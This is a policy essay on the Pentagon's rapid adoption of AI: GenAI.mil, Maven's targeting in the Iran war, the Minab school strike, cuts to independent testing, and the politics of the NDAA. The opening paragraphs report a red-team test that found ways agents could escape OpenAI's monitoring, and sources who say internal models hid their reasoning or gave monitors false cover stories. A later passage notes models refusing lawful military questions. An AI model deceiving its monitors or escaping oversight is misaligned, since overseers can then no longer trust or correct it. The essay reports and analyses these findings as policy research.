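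In October, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) described a three-week test for METR of whether OpenAI's own agents could escape the system that monitors them. Rein and Kaufman found several ways agents could have escaped, but they did not look for agents that had. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

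*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that Anthropic's and OpenAI's most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed that these models could be released safely. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold models back, and OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could delay releases. The sources are anonymous and the models unreleased, so outsiders can't check how common the behaviour is. But if the companies did release such models, the Pentagon would aim to deploy them within 30 days under Hegseth's schedule.

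This evidence affects the case for waiting as well as the case for fielding early. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe, even though the company knows its models better than any government tester. If a model can behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, six months of ordinary testing will reduce the chance of failure by less than officials expect. An advocate of speed could fairly conclude that such testing is not worth the wait.

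But the chance of failure then stays high, and the Pentagon has to limit the harm instead. It can give the model fewer permissions and keep people in a position to stop it. These limits have almost no effect on the usefulness of a logistics chatbot, but they take away some of the speed that made the Pentagon want an agent in the kill chain.

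## What has happened since the Pentagon put speed first?

Hegseth issued his AI strategy in January 2026, but much of what people now credit to it or blame on it began earlier. Engineers had been building Maven since 2017, Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's independent test office in May 2025, and GenAI.mil opened that December. The speed argument may still have influenced all three, since officials had been making it for years.

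### GenAI.mil

The clearest gain is that more people use AI at work. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, according to DefenseScoop's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (2026). James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, estimated that about half a million of them used it nearly every day. He said only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI, mostly models built in-house, when Trump returned to office.

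Half a million regular users, about one in six of the workforce, is real adoption. The 1.7 million figure is less informative because it includes anyone who tried the platform once. In June, Hegseth said 1.3 million users had entered more than 77 million prompts, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. That averages about 59 prompts per user over six months, so if some people were using the platform every day, many others must have barely used it.

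Officials' counts also conflict. In June, Michael said 1.5 million personnel were using the platform (DefenseScoop, 2026). *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) described them as daily users, three times as many as Mazol later estimated. Two days after Mazol spoke, Defense One's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) reported more weekly users than he said had ever used the platform. The officials may have been counting different things, such as visits rather than people.

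Evidence of benefit is much thinner. Michael said AI had cut the work on one report to Congress from 200 hours to five, according to Fortune (2026). Congress required about 1,400 such reports in 2020. If AI saved 195 hours on every one, the Pentagon would gain about 273,000 hours a year, the work of roughly 130 full-time staff. But this calculation applies one official's estimate for one report to all of them and leaves out any time spent correcting errors. CDAO (2026) also says the platform cut many tasks "from months to days" but gives no comparison that outsiders could check.

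The platform's history also shows the limits of an order to hurry. Although Hegseth wants new models within 30 days of release, ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026 "after months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The comparison is a little unfair, because a vendor's first product needs more checks than an update from a vendor already on the network. Still, the Pentagon evidently kept requiring security approval after adopting the strategy.

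The next constraint may be a shortage of computing power, which no waiver can remove. Cameron Stanley, who leads CDAO, told the September conference where Mazol spoke that people were putting AI into everything. "That scares me, mainly because of capacity," he said, meaning computing power. He wanted the Pentagon to be more deliberate about matching the size of a model to the task.

### Maven in the Iran war

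The American and Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the American military used Maven, with Anthropic's Claude running inside it, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is one target every minute and a half, though many people were working at once and planners had probably prepared some targets in advance. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. In written testimony to Congress in May, Stanley (2026) credited Maven and a companion data platform with enabling those strikes and speeding up targeting.

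The size of this speedup depends on the comparison. Kane and Chaudhry put the pace at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls it a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The reduction in labour may be even larger. Tom's Hardware relays a report that about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war.

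This is the best evidence that military AI can make a large difference in a real war. But these figures all measure output. They don't show how many targets were correct or what the strikes achieved. Early official accounts of new weapons have been badly wrong before. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon and its contractors said that laser-guided weapons could destroy one target with one bomb. According to Inkstick, GAO later found that destroying each target had taken an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions.

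The January strategy deserves little credit for Maven's performance, because the war began only about seven weeks later. Stanley described the system as seven years in the making, according to DefenseScoop (2026). An advocate of speed could fairly ask why such a useful tool took so long, and a cautious official could answer that it would not have worked without those years of development and use.

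The strategy may have done more to spread Maven. Tom's Hardware reported more than 20,000 active users earlier in 2026, and by September DefenseScoop was reporting more than 100,000. But a war is also a strong reason to give people a tool, so the growth might have happened without the strategy.

Nine days into the war, the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, signed a memorandum to make Maven a formal programme with its own long-term budget. He wrote that the change would enable "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear lines of accountability for performance, according to Bloomberg (2026). This suggests that the Pentagon was still setting up some of the checks on its main targeting software after it had helped to strike thousands of targets, though Maven may have been tested earlier.

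### Agent Network and the July deadline

In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, one of the strategy's seven pace-setting projects. Its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders targeting options "within seconds", according to Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). The Pentagon said the agents do not select targets autonomously. CDAO leads the project with several regional commands, including those for the Pacific and Latin America, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*.

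The launch came within the six months that Hegseth had allowed for first demonstrations. In August, however, Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the Pentagon had missed its July deadline for demonstrations across the projects and had said nothing about their status. The claim of silence goes too far, since the June announcement covered one of the projects and officials often talk about GenAI.mil. CDAO also publicized a June hackathon in San Diego to support two others, Open Arsenal and Enterprise Agents.

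The first charge is harder to check. A launch shows that officials think a tool is ready to try, but not that it works, and a hackathon shows only that people are working on the technology. There appears to be no later public statement that the missing demonstrations took place. The Pentagon may have held some in secret, which would be unsurprising for a project like Swarm Forge, but outsiders cannot count those as results.

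GenAI.mil has produced the most results of the projects on Hegseth's list, but it was already running when he added it. Its growth therefore doesn't show that naming a single leader and setting a six-month deadline produces working AI. A missed deadline wouldn't mean the method fails, since a project that delivers a few months late would still be far quicker than a major weapon programme.

### The school in Minab

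One strike in the Iran war killed about 120 children at a school in the southern city of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that American officials quoted in the press have blamed out-of-date intelligence, warnings that nobody acted on, and too much trust in AI. As of 26 November, almost nine months after the war began, the Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation.

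Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but outsiders cannot refute it without the Pentagon's findings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike. According to The Next Web, he also said he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

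Not all of the reported causes involve AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, largely because officials relied on old maps and databases that did not show the embassy's new address. The officials were not using AI and had far fewer targets to check. If Maven listed the school because someone had failed to update a database, a better model might have repeated the mistake, or it might have caught it by comparing the old entry with recent images.

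Speed could still have contributed. A staff that handles 1,000 targets a day has less time to look at each one than if it handled 100, unless the software does the checking or more people help. An analyst under that pressure is more likely to accept a recommendation without asking how old the information is. Over-reliance on AI could plausibly lead to such a strike in this way, but nobody has established that this happened at Minab.

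The evidence against the January strategy is even weaker. No public source shows that a waiver, a shortened test or a newly fielded model had any part in the strike. Biden's restrictions on AI estimates of civilian casualties were formally still in force, because Trump did not replace them until June. The Pentagon presumably has most of the information that would settle the matter: where the target's coordinates came from, whether Maven ranked it, who raised a warning, and how long anyone spent checking the target.

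### Fewer independent testers

The speed argument's effect on DOT&E is much better documented. In his order of 27 May 2025, Hegseth wrote that the office performed redundant work that the law did not require. Military Times (2025) reported his complaint that this work affected "our ability to rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems to the warfighter". He also expected to save $300 million a year, so speed was not his only reason.

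GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists what happened to the office's civilian posts and to the number of programmes it watches:

| | Before the order | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts | 126 | 30 in June 2025, 45 by January 2026 |
| Posts for land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4, then 5 |
| Posts for cyber assessment | 10 | 5, then 9 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |

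News reports gave different sizes for the cut because they started from different totals. Hegseth's order removed about three quarters of the authorized civilian posts. But the office had only 94 people at the time, including military staff, and the order left room for 46, a cut of about half from actual staffing.

The office partly protected its cyber work. But it lost its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff told GAO they were now responsible for more programmes, some in fields they didn't know. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

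Having fewer staff only partly explains the shorter oversight list. Some programmes had finished testing, and others had merged or ended. The small number of fast-track programmes on the list is more worrying. In February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes in the middle tier of acquisition. Its staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid tests that the law requires of major programmes.

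GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, but it did not report that the change had gotten any weapon to troops sooner. It also found no case of a faulty weapon escaping detection. Such a case could take years to emerge, and a smaller office is less likely to find it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* quotes former senior officials who thought the cut could speed up fielding but sacrifice an independent check.

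Hegseth openly accepted this trade-off in November 2025, when he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the Pentagon would accept more failed purchases so that troops could get what they need sooner. This makes sense when a purchase fails before anyone depends on it. But when a weapon fails in use, the acquisition risk becomes an operational risk, and DOT&E's job is to find such failures before the weapon is used.

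Further cuts may follow. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would reduce DOT&E's funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) puts the earlier cut, from the 2025 reorganization, at almost 80 percent. Congress decides the final amount, and the Senate Armed Services Committee seems to want the office to do more. Its draft NDAA would have DOT&E ensure that autonomous weapons work against an enemy who adapts to them, and would create a central record of failures and near misses, which would make accidents like Minab easier to learn from.

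Congress ordered DOT&E to report on the effects of the reorganization within 60 days of the 2026 spending law, but by May the office had not done so.

### The responsible AI office

The Pentagon calls its work on making AI safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI". GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, describes the aim of this work as faster adoption through greater trust, much as the NSCAI had argued. CDAO has a division for this work, and the Pentagon authorized ten posts for it in 2023.

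*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that only three of the ten were filled by February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. By then the department had reported 378 uses of AI, and CDAO thought the true number was higher.

At least two other causes are as likely as the January strategy to explain these vacancies. The first is that Hegseth froze civilian hiring across the Pentagon in February 2025. The department lost about 78,000 civilian posts that year, roughly a tenth of the total, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. The second is CDAO's move under Michael in August 2025. Andrew Mapes, one of the office's leaders, says in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026)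 that the move lets it work "much more quickly". If he is right, the reorganization that may have left the safety posts empty has also helped adoption.

Some of the neglect began before Hegseth took office. The council that coordinates responsible AI across the services stopped meeting in late 2024, under Biden, and did not meet again until August 2025. Officials told GAO they had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. By April 2026, the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

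Officials in four parts of the department told GAO that during the pause they had run into problems the council could have helped with. For instance, Air Force officials building their own oversight system had trouble learning what others were doing.

GAO also asked ten military organizations about one AI project each. Four had not identified the project's operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor its outputs, but nine had at least begun to set up an oversight body, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The survey ran in summer 2025, so it describes conditions before the January strategy. GAO warned against generalizing from the ten cases to the whole department.

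The Pentagon agreed to both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the division's staffing. GAO has set no date for checking that the Pentagon does so. Meanwhile, the demand for evaluation has grown. On 1 May 2026, during its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI vendors on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry say it has not added evaluation staff or facilities to match.

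### What tests of the models can show

Even a fully staffed office would need good tests. *ARMOR 2025*, by Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) at Virginia Tech, is an attempt at one for language models, with 519 multiple-choice questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. Three families of AI models drafted the questions from the official texts, and people checked them.

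Johns and colleagues gave the questions to 21 models. Average scores ranged from 81.1 percent for the small Mistral 7B to 95.4 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. The best models got roughly 24 questions wrong and the worst nearly 100. Scores were lower on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees than on more clear-cut rules. Most of the models were small, and newer ones have replaced nearly all of them, so the scores are of little use for judging the models GenAI.mil or Maven runs today.

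The test's format is a more lasting problem. One question describes a valuable target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians. The right answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the expected harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. One wrong answer is that civilians killed incidentally have no protection. A model can pick the right answer and still fail to identify a building on its target list as a school. ARMOR can help rule out a model that gets the law wrong, but a high score doesn't show that a model will apply the law.

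The test also lends some support to the case for fewer restrictions on military models. A few models refused to answer lawful questions, apparently because words such as "engage" set off their safety filters. Refusals were rare, but they tended to come on important subjects such as when troops may open fire, where failing to answer can also put troops in danger.

Agents are harder to test than chatbots. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* and found eight assumptions behind them. Testers assume, for example, that a system will behave much the same way in repeated trials, that its inputs can be specified in advance, and that results stay valid until somebody changes the system. Richard and colleagues argue that all eight assumptions hold less well for agents.

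If the program that ranks vehicles in drone video became an agent, it could choose which video feeds and databases to consult, remember its earlier rankings, and pass work to other agents. Testers might approve it in March after hundreds of good runs. By June its memory would have changed and it might be relying on a database they had never seen, even though nobody had updated the software. The March test results would no longer describe the program that analysts were using.

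Richard and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot support a broad claim such as "this system is safe for battle management". As the methods mature, testers could support narrower claims, such as that an agent works within a defined mission, that a separate control blocks certain actions while the agent runs, or that the agent's answers vary only within a certain limit from one run to the next. The paper reviews methods, and its conclusions about command systems come from analysis and imagined scenarios. Richard and colleagues did not test Agent Network, though they cite the Pentagon's promise to subject it to "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

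They recommend introducing agents in stages rather than waiting a long time to field them, because some of the evidence can come only from use. They also recommend monitoring the agents and giving test results an expiry date. This is close to what advocates of speed mean by fixing systems in the field. But it requires staff to monitor the agents and withdraw them when test results expire, and the Pentagon has been losing such staff or failing to hire them.

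### The Army's new command network

Both sides cite the Army's experience with Next Generation Command and Control, a network that gives commanders and soldiers shared data and applications, some of which use AI. A team led by Anduril that included Palantir and Microsoft quickly built the prototype for one division. In September 2025, the Army's chief technology officer wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk". Reuters reported on the memo the next month.

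The faults were basic. The network let any authorized user reach all the applications and data, whatever their clearance, and did not adequately record what users did. Some outside applications had not been through the Army's security assessment, and one of them had 25 serious flaws in its code. "We cannot verify that the software itself is secure," the memo's author wrote.

The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, replied that the memo had helped the service sort and fix the problems. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform.

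Safety advocates see the case as an example of what happens when a team builds first and adds security later. An enemy that got into the network could have stayed there undetected. Advocates of speed see a success, because the Army found the flaws in a prototype with one division, before a war and early enough to fix them cheaply. They can also argue that soldiers might have waited years to see the network under the old process.

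Both are partly right. Rapid development probably explains why the prototype lacked controls that a finished system would have had. But the early trial did limited harm because few soldiers had the network and because an official outside the development team examined it and could write bluntly about its flaws. Most of those flaws were ordinary computer security lapses, so they are little evidence of whether AI gives good advice. In September 2026, DefenseScoop reported that the much larger III Armored Corps was receiving a baseline version of the network, so any flaw the Army has missed could now affect far more soldiers.

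## How does the argument win money and rule changes?

The Army needs money from Congress to extend a network from one division to a corps, and some of the rules that slow its purchases are laws, which only Congress can change. Advocates of faster AI adoption have therefore had to persuade legislators as well as defense secretaries. They have often succeeded, partly for reasons that have little to do with whether the argument is right.

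### Bills that Congress could copy

The scholar Jordan Tama studied 51 national security commissions and found that those created without a crisis generally had about 31 percent of their recommendations fully adopted, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Recipe for Success* (2025).

The NSCAI improved its chances by drafting legislation for Congress. Its *Appendices and Blueprints* includes draft legislative language and a table of recommended funding. In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) told two House subcommittees that they had also drafted executive orders, to help Congress and the president "move rapidly".

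The commission also timed its recommendations to fit Congress's schedule. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* explained that it was releasing ideas before its final report because the 2020 authorization and budget bills were an important opportunity. Defense Daily's *AI Commission Urges Congress To Retain Key Recommendations* reported that it later pressed Congress to keep its provisions in the final text. The commission's sponsors included Jim Langevin, a Democrat, and Elise Stefanik, a Republican, who led the House subcommittee on military technology. MeriTalk reported that the two had worked together to establish the commission in the 2019 NDAA and then to get its recommendations into law.

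The commission counted 19 of its recommendations in the 2021 NDAA, according to WIRED's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021). One had the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center report directly to the deputy defense secretary. Another told the Pentagon to use an existing exchange programme to bring in AI specialists from technology companies. Because a modest instruction like that one counts the same as a reorganization, the total is a better measure of the commission's access than of its effect.

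Langevin and Stefanik got nearly a dozen more of the commission's proposals into the House committee's version of the fiscal 2022 bill, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC’s FY ‘22 NDAA*. There appears to be no similar count for the final law. When it passed, an analyst quoted by CNAS (2021) called it a solid first step but wanted more investment in AI research infrastructure and stronger measures on recruiting talent. So the commission did less well on talent, the problem it cared about most.

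The 2022 law also made the commission's advice harder to ignore. Section 247, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*, required the defense secretary to report to Congress each year for two years on every recommendation the commission had made about the Pentagon. He had to give a plan and timeline for each one he accepted and justify refusing any he thought unwise or impractical. These duties covered proposals for better testing as well as for faster adoption.

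The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress also created in the 2019 NDAA, used the same method for a different cause. It turned 54 of its 82 recommendations into more than 250 pages of draft law and got 22 provisions into the 2021 NDAA. Its executive director, Mark Montgomery, thought the pandemic had helped by disrupting lobbyists, since "people who were looking to fill their NDAA trough had our stuff". This account comes from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which houses the commission's successor and so is partly judging its own work. But the similar results suggest that the NSCAI owed much of its success to good drafting and timing, and that safety advocates could use the same method.

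### A bill that has to pass

Most bills die, but by fiscal 2022 Congress had enacted an NDAA for 61 consecutive years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act*. A provision that stays in the bill is therefore almost certain to become law. President Trump vetoed the 2021 NDAA over matters unrelated to AI, including the names of military bases. The House overrode him 322 to 87 and the Senate 81 to 13, LexBlog reported. The commission's provisions became law with the rest of the bill.

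Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, writes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has happened in the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The latest one ran to 1,259 pages. In June 2026, the House Armed Services Committee dealt with about 900 amendments to the 2027 version in 14 hours before approving it 44 to 12, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). That is an average of less than a minute per amendment, though committees usually pass many in batches. The longest debate was about restoring new names to nine Army bases.

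A bill this big attracts other causes. In its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for measures on organized shoplifting and on the government's export bank. It also backed a trial of commercial data centres in orbit, arguing that adversaries were "rapidly" developing computing in space and that America had to "move with urgency". The passage gives no evidence about what those adversaries have built, and a member of Congress with 900 amendments to consider is unlikely to ask for it.

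A bill that speeds up AI adoption can also include safeguards. The 2026 NDAA required security frameworks for AI that include continuous monitoring and procedures for reporting incidents, according to Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025). The Senate committee's 2027 draft includes its proposed rules on autonomous weapons. An outside group's proposal in With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) would make the head of CDAO responsible for threats from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people.

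### Who gets the blame

In February 2005, Marines in Iraq filed an urgent request for 1,169 vehicles built to withstand roadside bombs. The Pentagon's inspector general later faulted the Marine Corps for not acting on it. Investigators could identify who had failed because the request had a date, a number and an office responsible for it.

When testing prevents a death, usually no one can identify the person it saved. If testers find that the drone-video program mistakes tractors for missile launchers, and engineers fix it, no one will know which farmer would have died. But the testers' budget and the months of delay are on record, and a legislator can ask a named official to explain them.

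Congress has begun to penalize delay. Besides the limits on officials' travel, Field found many reporting requirements in the Senate's 2027 bill, and the Senate promises "accountability measures" in its summary for carrying out the previous year's purchasing reforms. The travel limits give officials a reason to show progress on those reforms, but no similar reason to ask for another month of tests.

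For officials lower in the Pentagon, the incentives can favour delay. If hackers get into a network, investigators will find the signature of the official who granted the authorization to operate. If the official refuses authorization and a headquarters goes without useful software, probably nobody outside the programme will notice. Advocates of speed can fairly complain about this, and it helps explain why a defense secretary and a network security officer can each act sensibly and still disagree.

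Officials can also be blamed for moving too fast when the harm is public and the cause is clear, as with the V-22 crash in 2000. The Minab strike was public, but outsiders can't tell which official or decision to blame, if any, without the Pentagon's findings.

### Claims that outsiders can't check

A warning that China is pulling ahead may be based on secret intelligence, which makes it hard to challenge. Critics can't see the intelligence, and officials who have seen evidence against the warning may not be free to say so. During the missile-gap scare, Eisenhower could not publish the spy-plane photographs that gave him reason to doubt that the Soviet Union was ahead.

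Bajraktari noted in *Letter from the Executive Director* that the NSCAI received both classified and unclassified briefings. The commission also kept its unclassified discussions largely private for its first year. According to EPIC, it held five full meetings between March 2019 and January 2020, none of them open to the public, and received more than 100 briefings.

EPIC sued in September 2019. In December, Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the commission had to release records under the Freedom of Information Act. The commission argued that it could not also be subject to the law on open advisory meetings. In June 2020, McFadden rejected that argument in *EPIC v. AI Commission* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia). He reasoned that a body can obey both laws by disclosing its past records under the first and holding its future meetings in public under the second. By then the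 commission had sent Congress its first recommendations for the 2021 NDAA.

The commission approved its final report at a public meeting in March 2021, and the two sides settled the case that July, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021). The lawsuit gave outsiders a look at how the commission worked but did little to help them check its warnings about China, because neither law gives the public access to properly classified intelligence.

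### A date to aim for

Legislators find it easier to act on a date than on a general worry. The NSCAI set 2025 as its target for an "AI-ready" Pentagon and warned that China could overtake America within a decade. Beijing had already published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, a goal that was easy to quote as if it were a forecast.

The commission set the 2025 target before anyone had agreed how to measure readiness. It asked the Pentagon to establish "AI and digital readiness performance goals", and one of Langevin and Stefanik's amendments for 2022 covered readiness goals, so the target did lead to action in Congress. But without an agreed measure, nobody could show in 2025 whether the Pentagon had met the target, and officials could set new deadlines, as Hegseth did in January 2026.

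### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The most ambitious of the new dates is 1 October 2027, when a military command for drones and other autonomous systems is due to open under a four-star officer. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that it is meant to have "service-like authorities". The usual model for this is Special Operations Command, which trains its own forces and has its own budget for buying equipment. Hegseth said the new command would "fuse procurement with operations at scale", so that troops, engineers and entrepreneurs could keep adapting their machines.

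He cannot create all of it alone. A new combatant command with these powers needs legislation, and an interim team called Project Agincourt is preparing the way. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a one-page memo of 30 November with the following deadlines:

- by 4 December 2026, send guidance to the forces and tell the services to set up careers in robotics
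- by 31 December, confer with Congress about the command's powers
- by 7 January 2027, nominate a commander
- by 1 October 2027, have the command able to begin work

According to the memo, if Congress does not pass a law, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". This weakens Congress's position, because refusing to legislate might not stop the project. But delegation can't give the command money that Congress has not appropriated, and the command will need a budget at once because its target date is the first day of fiscal 2028.

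The command could make fielding safer as well as faster. If the people who use a drone work beside the people who buy it, they can report a fault and get a change the same week. But a commander whose job is to spread autonomous systems is a poor substitute for an independent tester, and none of the deadlines Vincent reported is about testing.

Hegseth also announced Project Meridian, a study of how future wars will be fought and what technology they will need. Its co-directors are Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Palmer Luckey of Anduril and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich. Musk and Luckey know a great deal about building such technology quickly, and their companies could sell the Pentagon much of what the study recommends.

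### The money

The Pentagon's AI spending is hard to determine because officials keep changing what they count. The table gives the main published figures. Most are requests, and Congress may approve more or less.

| Fiscal year | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Just over $600 million | Unclassified AI spending, as estimated by the Congressional Research Service |
| 2020 request | $927 million | AI and machine learning, including Maven |
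| 2020 request | $3.7 billion | Uncrewed and autonomous systems |
| 2021 request | $841 million | AI |
| 2021 request | $1.7 billion | Autonomy |
| 2022 request | $874 million | AI |
| 2024 request | $1.8 billion | AI |
| 2025 request | $1.8 billion | AI |
| 2026 request | $13.4 billion | Autonomy and autonomous systems, including the vehicles themselves |
| 2027 request | Reportedly about $54 billion | Drones and autonomous warfare |
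| 2027 House Armed Services Committee | About $1.15 trillion | All defence programmes, authorized but not yet funded |
| 2027 Senate Appropriations Committee | $1.073 trillion | Everything in the main defence spending bill, with no total for AI |

The figures don't form a single series. A drone's airframe, engine and warhead count towards autonomy but not towards AI, so the increase from $1.8 billion to $13.4 billion is not a sevenfold rise in AI spending. Estimates for a single year can also differ widely. The $5 billion that Scharre cited for fiscal 2020 is more than five times what the Pentagon requested for AI that year. But requests for autonomous systems have grown too much since 2021 for changed definitions alone to explain the increase.

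The Senate Appropriations Committee has largely accepted the complaint about speed. In explaining its 2027 bill, it cites China and other adversaries and criticizes the "lagging pace" at which the Pentagon buys innovative technology. It recommends $92 billion more than the regular request for a wide range of priorities, including drones, defences against drones, ships and munitions.

The senators also doubt that money alone will speed things up. Trump asked for $350 billion of his proposed $1.5 trillion defence budget to come from a separate one-time bill, according to Roll Call. The Senate committee objects that the one-time money Congress approved in 2025 has moved more slowly than ordinary funds. Almost a year later, the government had committed only half of it.

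### Who gains from the argument

Four of the NSCAI's 15 commissioners worked for companies that competed for Pentagon cloud contracts. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Andrew Moore led AI for Google's cloud business, and Eric Horvitz directed research at Microsoft. According to the NSCAI, Republican congressmen nominated Catz and Jassy, a Democrat nominated Horvitz, and Trump's first defense secretary, James Mattis, nominated Moore.

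Some of the commission's advice would have benefited these firms. It advised the Pentagon to run AI projects on a platform that used services from "a pool of vetted cloud companies", and to automate office work with commercial AI. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organize protests at Google against its work on Maven, told WIRED that the commission was "extraordinarily conflicted". Bajraktari replied that most commissioners came from outside the technology industry and that they had consulted hundreds of companies and academics.

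Moore and Horvitz abstained from the commissioners' vote on two chapters of the final report, chapter 2 on the foundations of future defence and chapter 11 on domestic AI innovation, according to VentureBeat. Horvitz said he had also stayed out of drafting recommendations on the government's relations with industry, Defense One reported. VentureBeat mentioned no abstention by Catz or Jassy, whose companies had similar interests.

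WIRED noted in 2021 that Schmidt had invested in Rebellion Defense, a Pentagon contractor. In October 2022, CNBC reported that he and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. CNBC found no sign that he had broken ethics rules, and his spokesperson had told WIRED that Pentagon lawyers reviewed his paperwork. The government blacked out details of the ethics disclosures it released to EPIC, so the public could not do its own review.

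The commission's defenders can reply that most people who understand AI work in the industry, and that a panel without them might have known little about what the technology could do. Commissioner Steve Chien, who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, said the country needed academia, traditional contractors and technology firms. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon policy chief, called the commission's report "probably the most important commission report since the 9/11 Commission", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics* (2021).

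A claim can be true even if someone profits from it. Palantir stood to gain from its lawsuit against the Army, and it was right about the law. Established contractors also have a financial interest in how the Pentagon buys. Five of them receive about a third of its annual contract obligations, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), and some of that money might go to newer firms if the Pentagon bought differently.

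A commissioner's financial interest is a better reason to examine the commission's recommendations than to reject its account of the problem. The government does need computing power for AI, but a panel with members from four cloud companies is a poor judge of how much to buy from them. By the same reasoning, the commission's call for new kinds of testing deserves extra weight, since tougher tests would have made it harder for some of the same firms to sell to the Pentagon.

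Companies that sell AI have also increased their lobbying. The head of one industry group told Bloomberg Government that anyone who lobbies on technology has "probably rebranded" as an AI lobbyist. OpenAI's disclosed spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. These totals cover every kind of AI policy, including copyright and state laws, and are still much smaller than those of the big weapons makers. Lockheed Martin alone usually spends more than $10 million a year.

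Firms can also gain influence without registering as lobbyists. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies were "being welcomed with open arms" in Washington the same week that Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project held an event there. According to WIRED, Schmidt took the idea for the organization from a 1950s project led by Henry Kissinger, which called for an urgent military build-up after Sputnik.

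### Where the argument loses

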